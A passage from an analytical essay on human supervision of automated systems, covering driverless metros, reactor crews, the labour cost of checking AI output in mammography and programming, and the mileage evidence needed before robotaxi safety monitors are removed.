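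The operator then converted Line 1, its oldest, while keeping it open to passengers. Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1* describes what had to replace the driver. Barriers with doors now keep people off the track, cameras cover every car, and passengers can raise an alarm. If they do so on a moving train, it continues to the next station, where staff can reach it more easily. The system applies the emergency brakes in situations it does not recognise, and controllers cut the power when in doubt.

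Line 1 had about 250 drivers. The operator moved some to other lines, kept older ones until they retired, and retrained others for station or control-room jobs. *Comité ligne 1* (Île-de-France Mobilités, 2012), a report to the line's passenger committee, lists 16 new line assistants and 42 operations supervisors, and mentions more staff in stations. Those 58 jobs equal 23% of the drivers' jobs, so the conversion saved at most about three quarters of that labour.

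The 49 new trains planned for the line amounted to 0.8 for each of these 58 employees, compared with 0.2 for each driver before. If the metro runs 20 hours a day, keeping one post staffed takes about 4.5 employees, using the earlier assumptions about leave and breaks. The 58 employees would then fill about 13 posts, or one for every four trains, not counting controllers who already worked there.

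The project cost €600 million, including €400 million for trains. If we assume, for illustration, that each of the 192 jobs cut saved €60,000 a year, the savings would take about 17 years to repay the other €200 million. The operator also had reasons to automate besides saving labour. It expected to cut the gap between trains from 105 seconds to 85 once all the new trains had arrived, raising capacity from 34 trains an hour to 42.

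Line 1 could also add trains at short notice. When another line failed on the evening of January 9, 2012, Line 1 ran 32 trains instead of the scheduled 16. A line with a driver in every cab would have needed 16 more drivers.

*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* suggests, based on 23 metro lines, that running trains without staff on board could cut total staff by 30% to 70%. Wage costs may fall by less if the remaining workers earn more. The range is wide partly because operators choose how much service to provide. Researchers working with the Community of Metros, a group that compares its members' performance, found that some metros put an attendant on every train even though the trains can run without one.

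Saving labour on one line doesn't necessarily reduce an operator's total staff. According to *La gestion des ressources humaines de l'EPIC RATP* (2020), by the French national auditors, the Cour des comptes, the Paris operator's staff grew from 44,016 to 46,064 between 2012 and 2018, mostly because it ran more buses. Metro staff grew more slowly than metro service, so each employee supported more trains. But the comparison starts when the conversion of Line 1 was nearly complete, and it can't show how much of that change came from automation.

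### Reactor control rooms

The American company NuScale designed a nuclear plant with up to 12 small reactors and one control room. Existing rules did not cover such a plant, but they implied six licensed operators for three reactors run from a shared room. NuScale first proposed six operators for all 12 reactors, with one person monitoring them all in normal operation, and later reduced the crew to three.

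The company tested both plans in a full simulator of the control room. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company wrote three scenarios for the six-person crew, with the heaviest workloads and most serious risks, and that two crews went through each in August 2016 while examiners watched. The company then repeated the exercise with different scenarios and crews of three. Observers measured whether operators finished tasks in time, how heavy their workload was and whether they understood what was happening. Regulators checked that the simulator was realistic and that participants had not seen the results of the trial runs.

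Both three-person crews passed every scenario. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the regulator's independent advisers, accepted the plan. But two crews and three scenarios make only six runs, and even if the runs were independent, six passes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%. The tests show that three people can cope with the workload, but there were too few runs to establish that serious mistakes are rare.

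The reactors' design is stronger support for the plan. Operators can shut a reactor down easily, and it then cools itself without pumps. In the accidents the design must withstand, nobody has to act for 72 hours, which is long enough to call in a new crew. The simulator tests matter less when a mistake or slow response is unlikely to cause harm.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards still had reservations about NuScale's plan, which removed the separate engineering adviser that American plants had to add after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The committee wanted independent engineers present while the first plant started up. It also warned that operators might trust their computer displays too much, and recommended practice with confusing partial failures as well as complete ones.

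At 5.4 employees per post, the smaller crew reduces the payroll for these posts from about 32 people to 16. These figures exclude guards, maintenance workers and the extra senior operator needed during refuelling. Counting reactors per operator exaggerates the saving because NuScale's reactors are smaller. Its plan has four reactors per operator, eight times as many as the three-reactor plant with six operators. But 12 modules of 77 megawatts, the size in NuScale's newer design, would produce 308 megawatts per operator, compared with 500 for three ordinary reactors of 1,000 megawatts.

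### Which features predict the ratio

The table compares these systems with Waymo's robotaxis. Each ratio counts only the people who supervise or operate the machines.

| System | Time to harm | Safe stop | Severity | Surroundings | Supervision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Seconds near the ground, often minutes in cruise | Only on a runway | Hundreds of deaths | Open, with air traffic control | One aircraft per two pilots |
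| Reaper drone | Similar to an airliner | Only on a runway | Deaths on the ground, especially from weapons | Open, sometimes hostile | One flying aircraft per pilot and sensor operator |
| Delivery drone | Seconds | Landing, or a parachute on some models | Usually one person hurt | Open, at low height | Up to 50 drones per pilot, as reported for Wing |
| Driverless metro | Seconds | Braking on the track | Hundreds of people on board | Closed | About four trains per added post on Line 1 |
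| NuScale reactor | At least 72 hours in the accidents it must withstand | Shutdown and self-cooling | Potentially a regional disaster | Closed | Four reactors per operator, as proposed |
| Waymo robotaxi | Seconds | Usually the roadside | Up to a few deaths | Open | 17 to 24 moving cars per assistant |

Whether a machine can stop safely best predicts how many machines one person supervises. Airliners and Reaper drones can't stop in the air, and each has at least one person of its own. In all the other systems, the machines can usually stop or land where they are, and one person supervises several. Six examples are too few to prove a rule, but the difference is large and the reason is clear, since a machine that has stopped safely can wait while its supervisor deals with another.

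Time to harm predicts the ratio less well than one might expect from the earlier calculations. A metro train, a delivery drone and a robotaxi can all hurt someone within seconds, yet each has a high ratio. Their operators rely on barriers, light construction or automatic braking to prevent the fastest accidents, and employ people mainly to deal with what happens afterwards.

The severity of a possible accident is a poor guide by itself to how many supervisors a system needs. A reactor accident could do far more damage than a falling drone, but both systems have many machines per supervisor. Greater severity mainly raises the standard of proof a regulator requires before allowing fewer people. NuScale had to show that its reactors could stay safe for days without human action, whereas Wing can partly rely on its drones being too light to do much damage.

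Closed surroundings help because the machine has fewer things to recognise. Barriers on a metro platform remove most of the need to look for people on the track, so there are fewer chances for errors to go unnoticed. Robotaxis drive on open streets without such protection. Waymo's high ratio of cars to remote staff shows that a company can supervise many cars there with few people, but its remote team can miss mistakes, as it did at roadworks.

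Metros don't fit the pattern well, because Line 1 has fewer trains per added post than Waymo has moving cars per assistant, even though metros have a closed track and good brakes. A stopped train can trap hundreds of people and block every train behind it, so the operator keeps staff close by. The ratios also count different staff, since the Line 1 figure includes people who go to trains in trouble, while Waymo's leaves out its roadside crews.

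Better automation could let one pilot watch several Reaper military drones on their way to a patrol area, but once they arrive, people have to decide what to look at and whether to attack. That work takes continuous attention even when the aircraft flies perfectly.

Airliner cockpits went from three people to two because automation removed enough routine work for two to manage the rest. The features in the table don't explain the change, since aircraft still couldn't stop in the air and accidents could kill as many people as before. The lack of a safe stop explains why someone has to stay in the cockpit, but the case for a second pilot depends on how well one person can stay awake, notice their own mistakes and cope if something goes wrong.

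## Counting the time people spend checking AI output

People who check finished work, such as a program's reading of a scan or an AI model's code, don't have to wait for something to go wrong, so queues and sudden surges matter less. But they spend time on every case, including the ones the program got right, and this can use up most of the time the program saved.

### The saving per case

The labour saved on an average case is

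saving = T − C − e × R − M

- T is the time a person would take to do the work unaided.
- C is the time a person spends instructing the program and checking its output.
- e is the share of cases that the checker finds to be wrong.
- R is the time it takes to redo one of them.
- M is the extra loss from errors that the checker misses, compared with the errors people would have made unaided. Dividing the loss in dollars by the hourly cost of labour converts it into working time.

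Suppose a task takes a person an hour. Checking the program's version takes 36 minutes, or 60% as long, and the checker has to redo one case in five from scratch, which adds an average of 12 minutes per case. Using the program therefore saves 60 − 36 − 12 = 12 minutes per case, or 20%, before counting missed errors. Someone who knew only that the program got four cases in five right might have expected it to save 80%.

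The table shows the saving for other combinations, again leaving out missed errors.

| Checking time as a share of the original time | One case in 50 redone | One in five redone | Two in five redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 68% | 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | −20% |

In the example, the saving disappears if checking takes 48 minutes instead of 36, or if the checker has to redo two cases in five. If the program improved so that only one case in 50 had to be redone, the saving would rise from 20% to 38%. Halving the checking time with the same program would raise the saving from 20% to 50%, as long as the faster check caught as many errors.

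Missed errors can cancel the saving too. If labour costs $50 an hour, the 12 minutes saved per case are worth $10, so a single missed error costing $1,000 cancels the saving on 100 cases. The checker finds 20 errors in those 100 cases, and would have to find at least 20 of every 21 for the program to break even.

Comparisons of AI with human workers often leave out checking. Margondai and colleagues cite the widely repeated claim that AI models complete professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. That figure includes only the time and money spent running the model. In the example above, a program that produced its output instantly and for free would still save only 12 minutes of the hour.

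### One reader instead of two in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that automation can still save labour after counting the time spent checking its output comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the screening programme. The trial randomly assigned each woman's mammogram either to this standard reading or to an AI program first, which scored it from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

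Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, gave interim results for the first 80,000 women.

| | With the AI program | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Women called back | 861 | 817 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.5% |

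The program cut the number of readings by 44%, from 2.08 per woman to 1.16, counting the meetings at which radiologists discuss doubtful scans. Assuming 50 readings an hour, the researchers estimated that this saved about 740 hours, or 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. They did not measure the time saved.

That assumption would overstate the saving if radiologists slowed down to study the program's marks, but each reading would have to take almost 80% longer to cancel it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which readings took 149 seconds with AI support and 146 without it.

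Fewer readings could have meant more missed cancers, which can take time to discover. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings among all of the nearly 106,000 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with the program had found 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% for two readers. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76.

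That 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The trial was set up to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. Of the 41 additional cancers found in the interim results, 22 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some cancers of this kind never cause harm, so some of the extra ones may not have needed finding. Still, there is no sign in either set of results that more cancers were missed without the second reader.

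The program still saved labour mainly because it replaced a check instead of adding one. Sweden already had every scan read twice, so T was two readings and C was a little over one. Nobody had to redo the program's work when it was wrong, either, because a radiologist who disagreed with a score just made a different decision.

The score also concentrated second readings on the scans most likely to show cancer. Only 7% of scans scored 10, but they contained 85% of the cancers found by screening in the AI group. One in 14 of these scans showed cancer, compared with one in 164 across the whole group. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so second readers may have detected cancer more reliably while reading fewer scans. Lång and colleagues had hoped for an effect like this when they decided to show radiologists the scores.

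The trial took place at one centre, with one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists, so the saving could be smaller elsewhere. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites a non-randomised study in which reading work fell by 34%. A country that uses only one reader per scan could not make this saving unless it let the program decide some cases by itself.

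### Advice that takes time and adds little

Hospitals more often use AI as an adviser to a radiologist, who reads every case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without a program's estimate of the probability of disease. The researchers judged both against the combined opinion of five specialists.

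The program alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their answers towards them, but on average their accuracy did not improve. They also took 4% longer, or about seven seconds on a 2.8-minute reading. In the formula, C was larger than T, and M did not make up the difference.

The average combines two opposite effects. Advice helped when the program was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when the program was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes by radiologists, who gave the program's estimate too little weight compared with their own and treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

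The second mistake can make a radiologist more confident without any new evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and the radiologist then sees a shadow that raises the odds to three to one, or 75%. The program also reports 75%. If it found separate evidence, the odds would rise to nine to one, or 90%. If it responded to the same shadow, the probability should stay at 75%, and a radiologist who raises it to 90% is overconfident.

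Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so the advice contains useful information. Training might help people use it. In breast imaging, readers using AI in the experiment cited in *ESR Essentials* detected 86% of cancers instead of 83%, but they read no faster. To save time, an employer has to have people do fewer readings, as the Swedish trial did.

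Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the program, to a radiologist, or to both. They priced a reading at $10. If missing a disease costs less than about $100, the program should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, the share of cases that need a radiologist levels off at 51%, and in most of them the radiologist does better without seeing the program's estimate. For the finding they examined most closely, cloudy areas in the lungs, dividing cases this way would halve the reading time and still produce fewer errors than having radiologists read every case.

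That calculation considers one disease at a time, which makes the program look better than it is. A radiologist looking for cloudy areas may also notice a broken rib, which a hospital that skipped the radiologist's reading would miss. But the program dates from 2019, and a better one could safely take more cases.

### Letting the program clear scans alone

The Swedish results suggest how many cancers radiologists would miss if they stopped reading the scans that look safest. Radiologists found six cancers in the roughly 30,500 scans that scored between 1 and 7. If the program had cleared those scans without a radiologist, the number of readings would have fallen to about 16,000, or 81% below the usual practice. Screening would have found 238 cancers instead of 244, which is still more than the 203 found in the group with two readers.

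At 50 readings an hour, each of those six cancers took about 100 hours to find. At the $200 an hour used earlier for a radiologist, that is $20,000 per cancer. Many health services would pay that much to find a cancer early. But the same 100 hours spent on scans that scored 8 or 9 would find about 24 cancers, so a hospital with too few radiologists has a strong reason to let the program clear the safest scans and put its staff elsewhere.

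*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined a sample with far more cancers than usual. Scores of 1 to 7 covered 26 of the 949 cancers that screening had found (3%) and 109 of the 305 that appeared between screenings (36%). Two radiologists had also cleared the women in the second group, so keeping human readers would not have caught those 109 cancers. Removing the readers for these scores would have meant missing the other 26.

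Neither study tested a program that actually cleared scans without a radiologist, and some of the radiologists' work doesn't involve the image. Among the Swedish women whose scans had only one reader, a quarter of those called back had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A service that let software clear scans would still need someone to follow up those reports. Lång and colleagues also note that the legal position of a program that makes decisions without a radiologist is unsettled.

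### Trials of AI-assisted programming

In programming, where there is no second reader to remove, a person has to instruct the AI model, read the code it writes and fix it. Trials that time the whole task from start to finish are therefore the most useful, because their timings include all of C and e × R.

METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. On average, the developers' estimates of how AI affected their time were about 40 percentage points too favourable to AI.

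That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed a lot. METR's (2026) update reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial spent 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers spent 4% less time, and the margin again included zero.

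METR believes the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. If a developer had one such task for every nine ten-hour tasks on which AI saved 18% of the time, including it would raise the overall saving to 31%.

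Measuring labour time has also become harder, because people do other work while the AI runs. If a developer starts an AI agent, spends an hour on another task and then checks the agent's code for 20 minutes, only the 20 minutes count as labour on the agent's task.

People's own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean a time saving of 67%. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. METR's staff, who know about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

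The gap between speed and value arises partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. With AI, a researcher may spend an hour making an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. If nobody would have spent two days on it, T is not two days, and the dashboard is a small extra benefit that took an hour. If an employer counts such tasks as time saved, the total can exceed the hours staff used to work.

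None of these measurements covers the models released since the spring of 2026, so the saving today is probably larger. How much larger depends on whether checking has become faster as well as writing.

### Who reviews the extra code

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before adding it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

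Output per person had almost doubled by the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes. After comparing each developer with their own earlier record and allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 50% to AI. Developers did not achieve the gain by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and working longer explains at most a fifth of it. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

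The number of code changes per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

Faster writing puts pressure on review time. Suppose a change takes ten hours to write and two to review, so a team with 120 hours completes ten changes. If AI halves the writing time, each change takes seven hours and the team completes 17. To complete 20, the team must also halve the review time. Even if writing took no time, two-hour reviews would limit the team to 60 changes.

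The company may have lost nothing by reviewing less, since the share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of fixes after release both stayed flat. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have replaced it well. But these figures include only problems that people noticed, so they leave out any security hole that nobody has found yet. A company whose software could kill someone should want better evidence before it reviews less.

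Other companies publish how much code AI writes, but little about how much time people spend on it. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Google's chief executive said this year that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 changes a week that contain no human-written code. Reviewing Stripe's changes would occupy about eight full-time employees if each change took 15 minutes, or 33 if each took an hour. The labour saved depends on this review time, which neither company has to disclose.

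### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this bottleneck will spread through the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result follows a different formula:

cost of checking = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's pay, t is the time it takes to find out whether a result is right, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within seconds that code doesn't run, whereas an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often foresee the outcome. But experts are paid more, and one who checks twice as fast as a junior colleague for three times the pay costs 50% more per check.

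The two costs divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the Runaway Risk Zone, a company can produce output almost for free but can't afford to check it, and competition pushes it to release the output anyway. Releasing unchecked output can be profitable even when it does more harm than good, if other people bear most of the losses. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow because computing is getting cheaper and human attention isn't.

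They are right that checking limits the saving, as the first example showed. Their forecast that the gap must widen is less certain because it depends on assumptions about how the two costs change. In Sweden, AI made checking easier by showing radiologists where to look. Mammography also fits the formula badly. It can take two years to learn whether a scan was correctly cleared, but a radiologist spends only about a minute on it. The trial required that long wait, but hospitals that use the same program in the same way can rely on its results without repeating the wait for each woman.

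The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have analysed jobs whose tasks depend on one another, so that one bad step spoils the whole. Their O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, multiplies the quality of each step to get the quality of the result. If a program drafts a report at 90% quality and a person checks the sources at 80%, the result is 72%. If the person uses the time saved on drafting to check more carefully and reaches 95%, the result rises to about 86%.

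In such a job, automating one task makes the person's remaining work more valuable, so it may be best to spend the freed time on better checking rather than cut staff. The software company in He and colleagues' study instead used the time to make more changes. A labour count would show no saving from better checking and a large saving from making more changes, although better checking might be the better choice for a high-stakes system.

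People also need practice before they can check output expertly, and automation can take away the work that provides it. Catalini and colleagues call this danger the "Missing Junior Loop". Their equation for the growth of expertise multiplies education by practice, so a person with no practice gains no expertise, however much they study. Practice in a simulator counts, but usually for less than real work. The Swedish trial is a small example, because only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. A hospital that adopts the system needs another way for new radiologists to get that experience.

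It is unclear how far human work has shifted towards checking. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. Margondai and colleagues review similar evidence and conclude that the shift towards checking is so far barely visible in jobs data.

Existing staff also lose skill, and replacing it takes time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives an example in which staff lose 10% of their checking ability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To have enough ability throughout, the organisation must start with 37% more than it needs. In the same model, keeping staff able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the automated checker fails adds about 15% to costs if the checker is very good. It adds nothing if the checker is mediocre, because staff then get enough practice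 anyway.

C should include the time checkers spend practising. If practice takes up an eighth of their working time, the 36-minute check in the first example uses 41 minutes of working time, and the saving falls from 20% to about 11%. Checkers also get practice by redoing faulty cases while the program is poor. Once it improves, the company has to set aside time for practice.

### AI programs that check other AI programs

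The obvious way to ease the shortage is to let AI do the checking. Suppose the program in the first example still gets one case in five wrong, but a second program inspects its output. The second program flags 30% of all cases, including 90% of the errors and some false alarms. If people check only the flagged cases, checking takes 11 minutes per case, averaged over all cases, and redoing takes another 11. The saving per case rises from 12 minutes to 38 minutes, which are worth $32.

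Errors in 2% of cases now reach the customer unseen. If people working alone would have made none, the arrangement saves money as long as a missed error costs less than $1,600 ($32/0.02), as is true of much office work. If a missed error costs $100,000, the arrangement saves money only if the second program lets through no more than about one error in 650.

Adding a third and a fourth program catches fewer extra errors if the programs share blind spots, and Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers share them with the systems they check. If each program missed 10% of errors independently, two together would miss 1% and three would miss 0.1%. Even a few shared blind spots make those figures too low. The table assumes that half of each program's misses are errors that none of the programs can recognise.

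| AI checkers | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

However many programs the company adds, one in 20 errors gets through instead of one in 650. The checkers would also agree with one another about those errors, so their agreement would give people false confidence, much as the program's estimate misled Agarwal's radiologists.

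Mammography offers some evidence on how much blind spots overlap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of the Swedish trial's program on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1% for the older one. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. The upgrade did not measurably improve detection of the cancers radiologists had missed, so running both versions might add little protection.

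The same 45% suggests that pairing a program with people could help. Radiologists had cleared all of those women, yet the program put almost half of their scans in its highest-risk group, which normally holds about a tenth of scans. The program and the radiologists therefore don't miss all the same cancers. But a radiologist may not act on a high score, and some of these cancers were probably not yet visible. In the Swedish trial, cancers between screenings fell by only 12%, and may not have fallen at all.

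A checker is most useful when it works differently from the system whose output it checks. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test that runs the code can expose a mistake that every AI model missed when reading it. Tests help less if the same model wrote both the code and the tests, because both may reflect the same misreading of the task.

To find out how large a shared blind spot is, people have to check a sample of what the AI checkers approved. If errors remain in 2% of approved cases, checking 500 cases should turn up about ten errors and take 300 hours. If the company needs the rate to be nearer 0.03%, it would have to check more than 33,000 cases to find ten errors, which takes 20,000 hours. For routine work, checking the sample adds little labour. For high-stakes work, it can take more hours than the AI checkers save in their first year, unless the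 company handles enough cases to spread those hours over.

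## Deciding when supervision can be reduced

It takes a lot of checking to show that errors are rare. For a robotaxi, this means paying a safety monitor to ride in every car until there is enough evidence to remove them. Companies usually withdraw monitors in stages. Wong reports that Pony.ai's monitors sat first in the driver's seat, then in the front passenger seat, then in the back, before leaving the car altogether. In 2021 Sun Jian, the former driving instructor, assumed that fully driverless operation was at least seven or eight years away. By the end of 2022 the company had approval to test cars with nobody inside, and Sun moved to the remote team.

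Some companies add a stage in which one remote person watches each car.

| Where the supervisor is | What they can still do | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer and brake at once | Without corrections, the car would cause less harm than human drivers do |
| Passenger seat or back seat | Usually stop the car, and help passengers | The car reaches a safe stop by itself, and nobody has to stop it to prevent a crash |
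| Elsewhere, watching one car | Order a stop after a short delay, or give advice | The car asks for help when it needs it, so continuous watching finds almost no extra errors |
| Elsewhere, in a shared team | Answer requests | Before each rise in the supervision ratio, waits and wrong answers stay rare, even in a rehearsed surge |

Moving a human monitor from the front of the car to the back saves no labour, and neither does replacing them with a remote watcher for each car. Labour is saved only when each watcher starts to supervise more than one car. The company may have paid for years of monitors before that point, so it will be under pressure to take that step early.

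### How many miles without an accident are enough

Suppose accidents happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving x miles without one is

chance of no accidents = 2.718^(−r × x)

This chance falls to 5% when r × x is about 3, so

miles needed = 3 / r

If a car injures someone once every million miles on average, it has only a 5% chance of driving three million miles without injuring anyone. A company whose cars have driven that far without an injury can therefore be 95% confident that their true injury rate is below one in a million miles.

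In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to American road deaths. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, and so needed 275 million miles without a death. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that a car was safe enough before its release, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries. In February 2026 Waymo's fleet was driving four million miles a week, a rate that covers 275 million miles in 69 weeks. But it drives those miles with passengers on board, so the evidence comes after the decision to release the cars.

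If one death occurs, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Less severe crashes are more common, so their rates can be assessed much sooner.

| Outcome | Rate for human drivers per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which an airbag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
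| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

The death rate is a national average. Waymo calculated the other rates for surface streets in the places where its cars operate.

A company can learn about injuries after less than a million miles, but a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate. A car may have few minor collisions in town but fail to recognise a pedestrian on a fast, dark road. Another car may brake too sharply and cause many minor collisions but no deaths.

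### Why miles with a monitor mislead

A monitor prevents some of the crashes the company is trying to count. Suppose monitored cars have one injury crash per million miles, well below the human rate of 3.77. If monitors prevent nine out of ten such crashes, the cars would have ten per million miles without monitors, more than twice the human rate.

Counting takeovers instead has the opposite problem, since most of them prevent nothing serious. Sun's car might need five or six takeovers a day, or about 55,000 per million miles if it drove 100 miles a day. It would match human drivers on injuries only if no more than about one takeover in 14,600 prevented an injury. Finding the real share requires working out what would have happened without each takeover.

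The same problem affects Tesla's published safety figures for the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company, says Tesla promotes the software as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. A human driver supervises the software, so the figure describes the two together. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, about "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's figures. City driving also rose from 36% of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its report the following October, which could raise the crash rate even if the software stayed the same.

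Evidence from miles driven without a monitor can also go out of date. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, who points out that the 2016 calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as they do when the software is updated or the cars enter a new city. If Waymo updated its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. That would be enough to test for serious injuries, if none occurred, but far too few to test for deaths.

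After an update, the system's earlier record is still relevant because most of the software and all of the hardware stay the same, but counting it in full assumes that the update added no new faults. A reasonable compromise is to test the new version on recordings of past difficulties, then install it in a small part of the fleet before the rest.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest record of driving without anyone at the wheel. Its own comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives the approximate number of crashes, regardless of fault, implied by the differences Waymo published.

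| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports that companies must file under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports in the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are.

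Waymo's staff have published these methods in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. But the company chose the method and benefits from the result, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published one in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

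Injury crashes were 81% less common in the IIHS study, almost the same as Waymo's figure. All reportable crashes were 76% less common in Phoenix and 35% less common in San Francisco, but 4% more common in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The study may underestimate the overall reduction, because people fail to report many crashes that they should.

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and tired ones and people in old cars. This is the right way to judge whether robotaxis improve on today's traffic, but it doesn't show that they are safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. The rates for human drivers exclude freeways, so the comparison can't show how safe Waymo's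 cars are there.

Some crashes may also be missing from the serious-injury count, because Waymo leaves a crash's status unknown until it obtains the police report. Even if the true number were six instead of three, the reduction would still be about 90%. There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even no deaths at all would barely be enough to show that Waymo does better.

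A remote team supported Waymo's cars throughout all these miles. The miles are good evidence that the cars don't need monitors on city streets, but they don't show that Waymo could manage with half as many remote assistants.

### Tesla's removal of monitors

Tesla removed monitors on much less evidence. Its robotaxis started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a monitor in each car. By mid-January 2026 they had driven an estimated 800,000 miles and had 14 crashes, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Motorhead dates the first removals of monitors to January 22.

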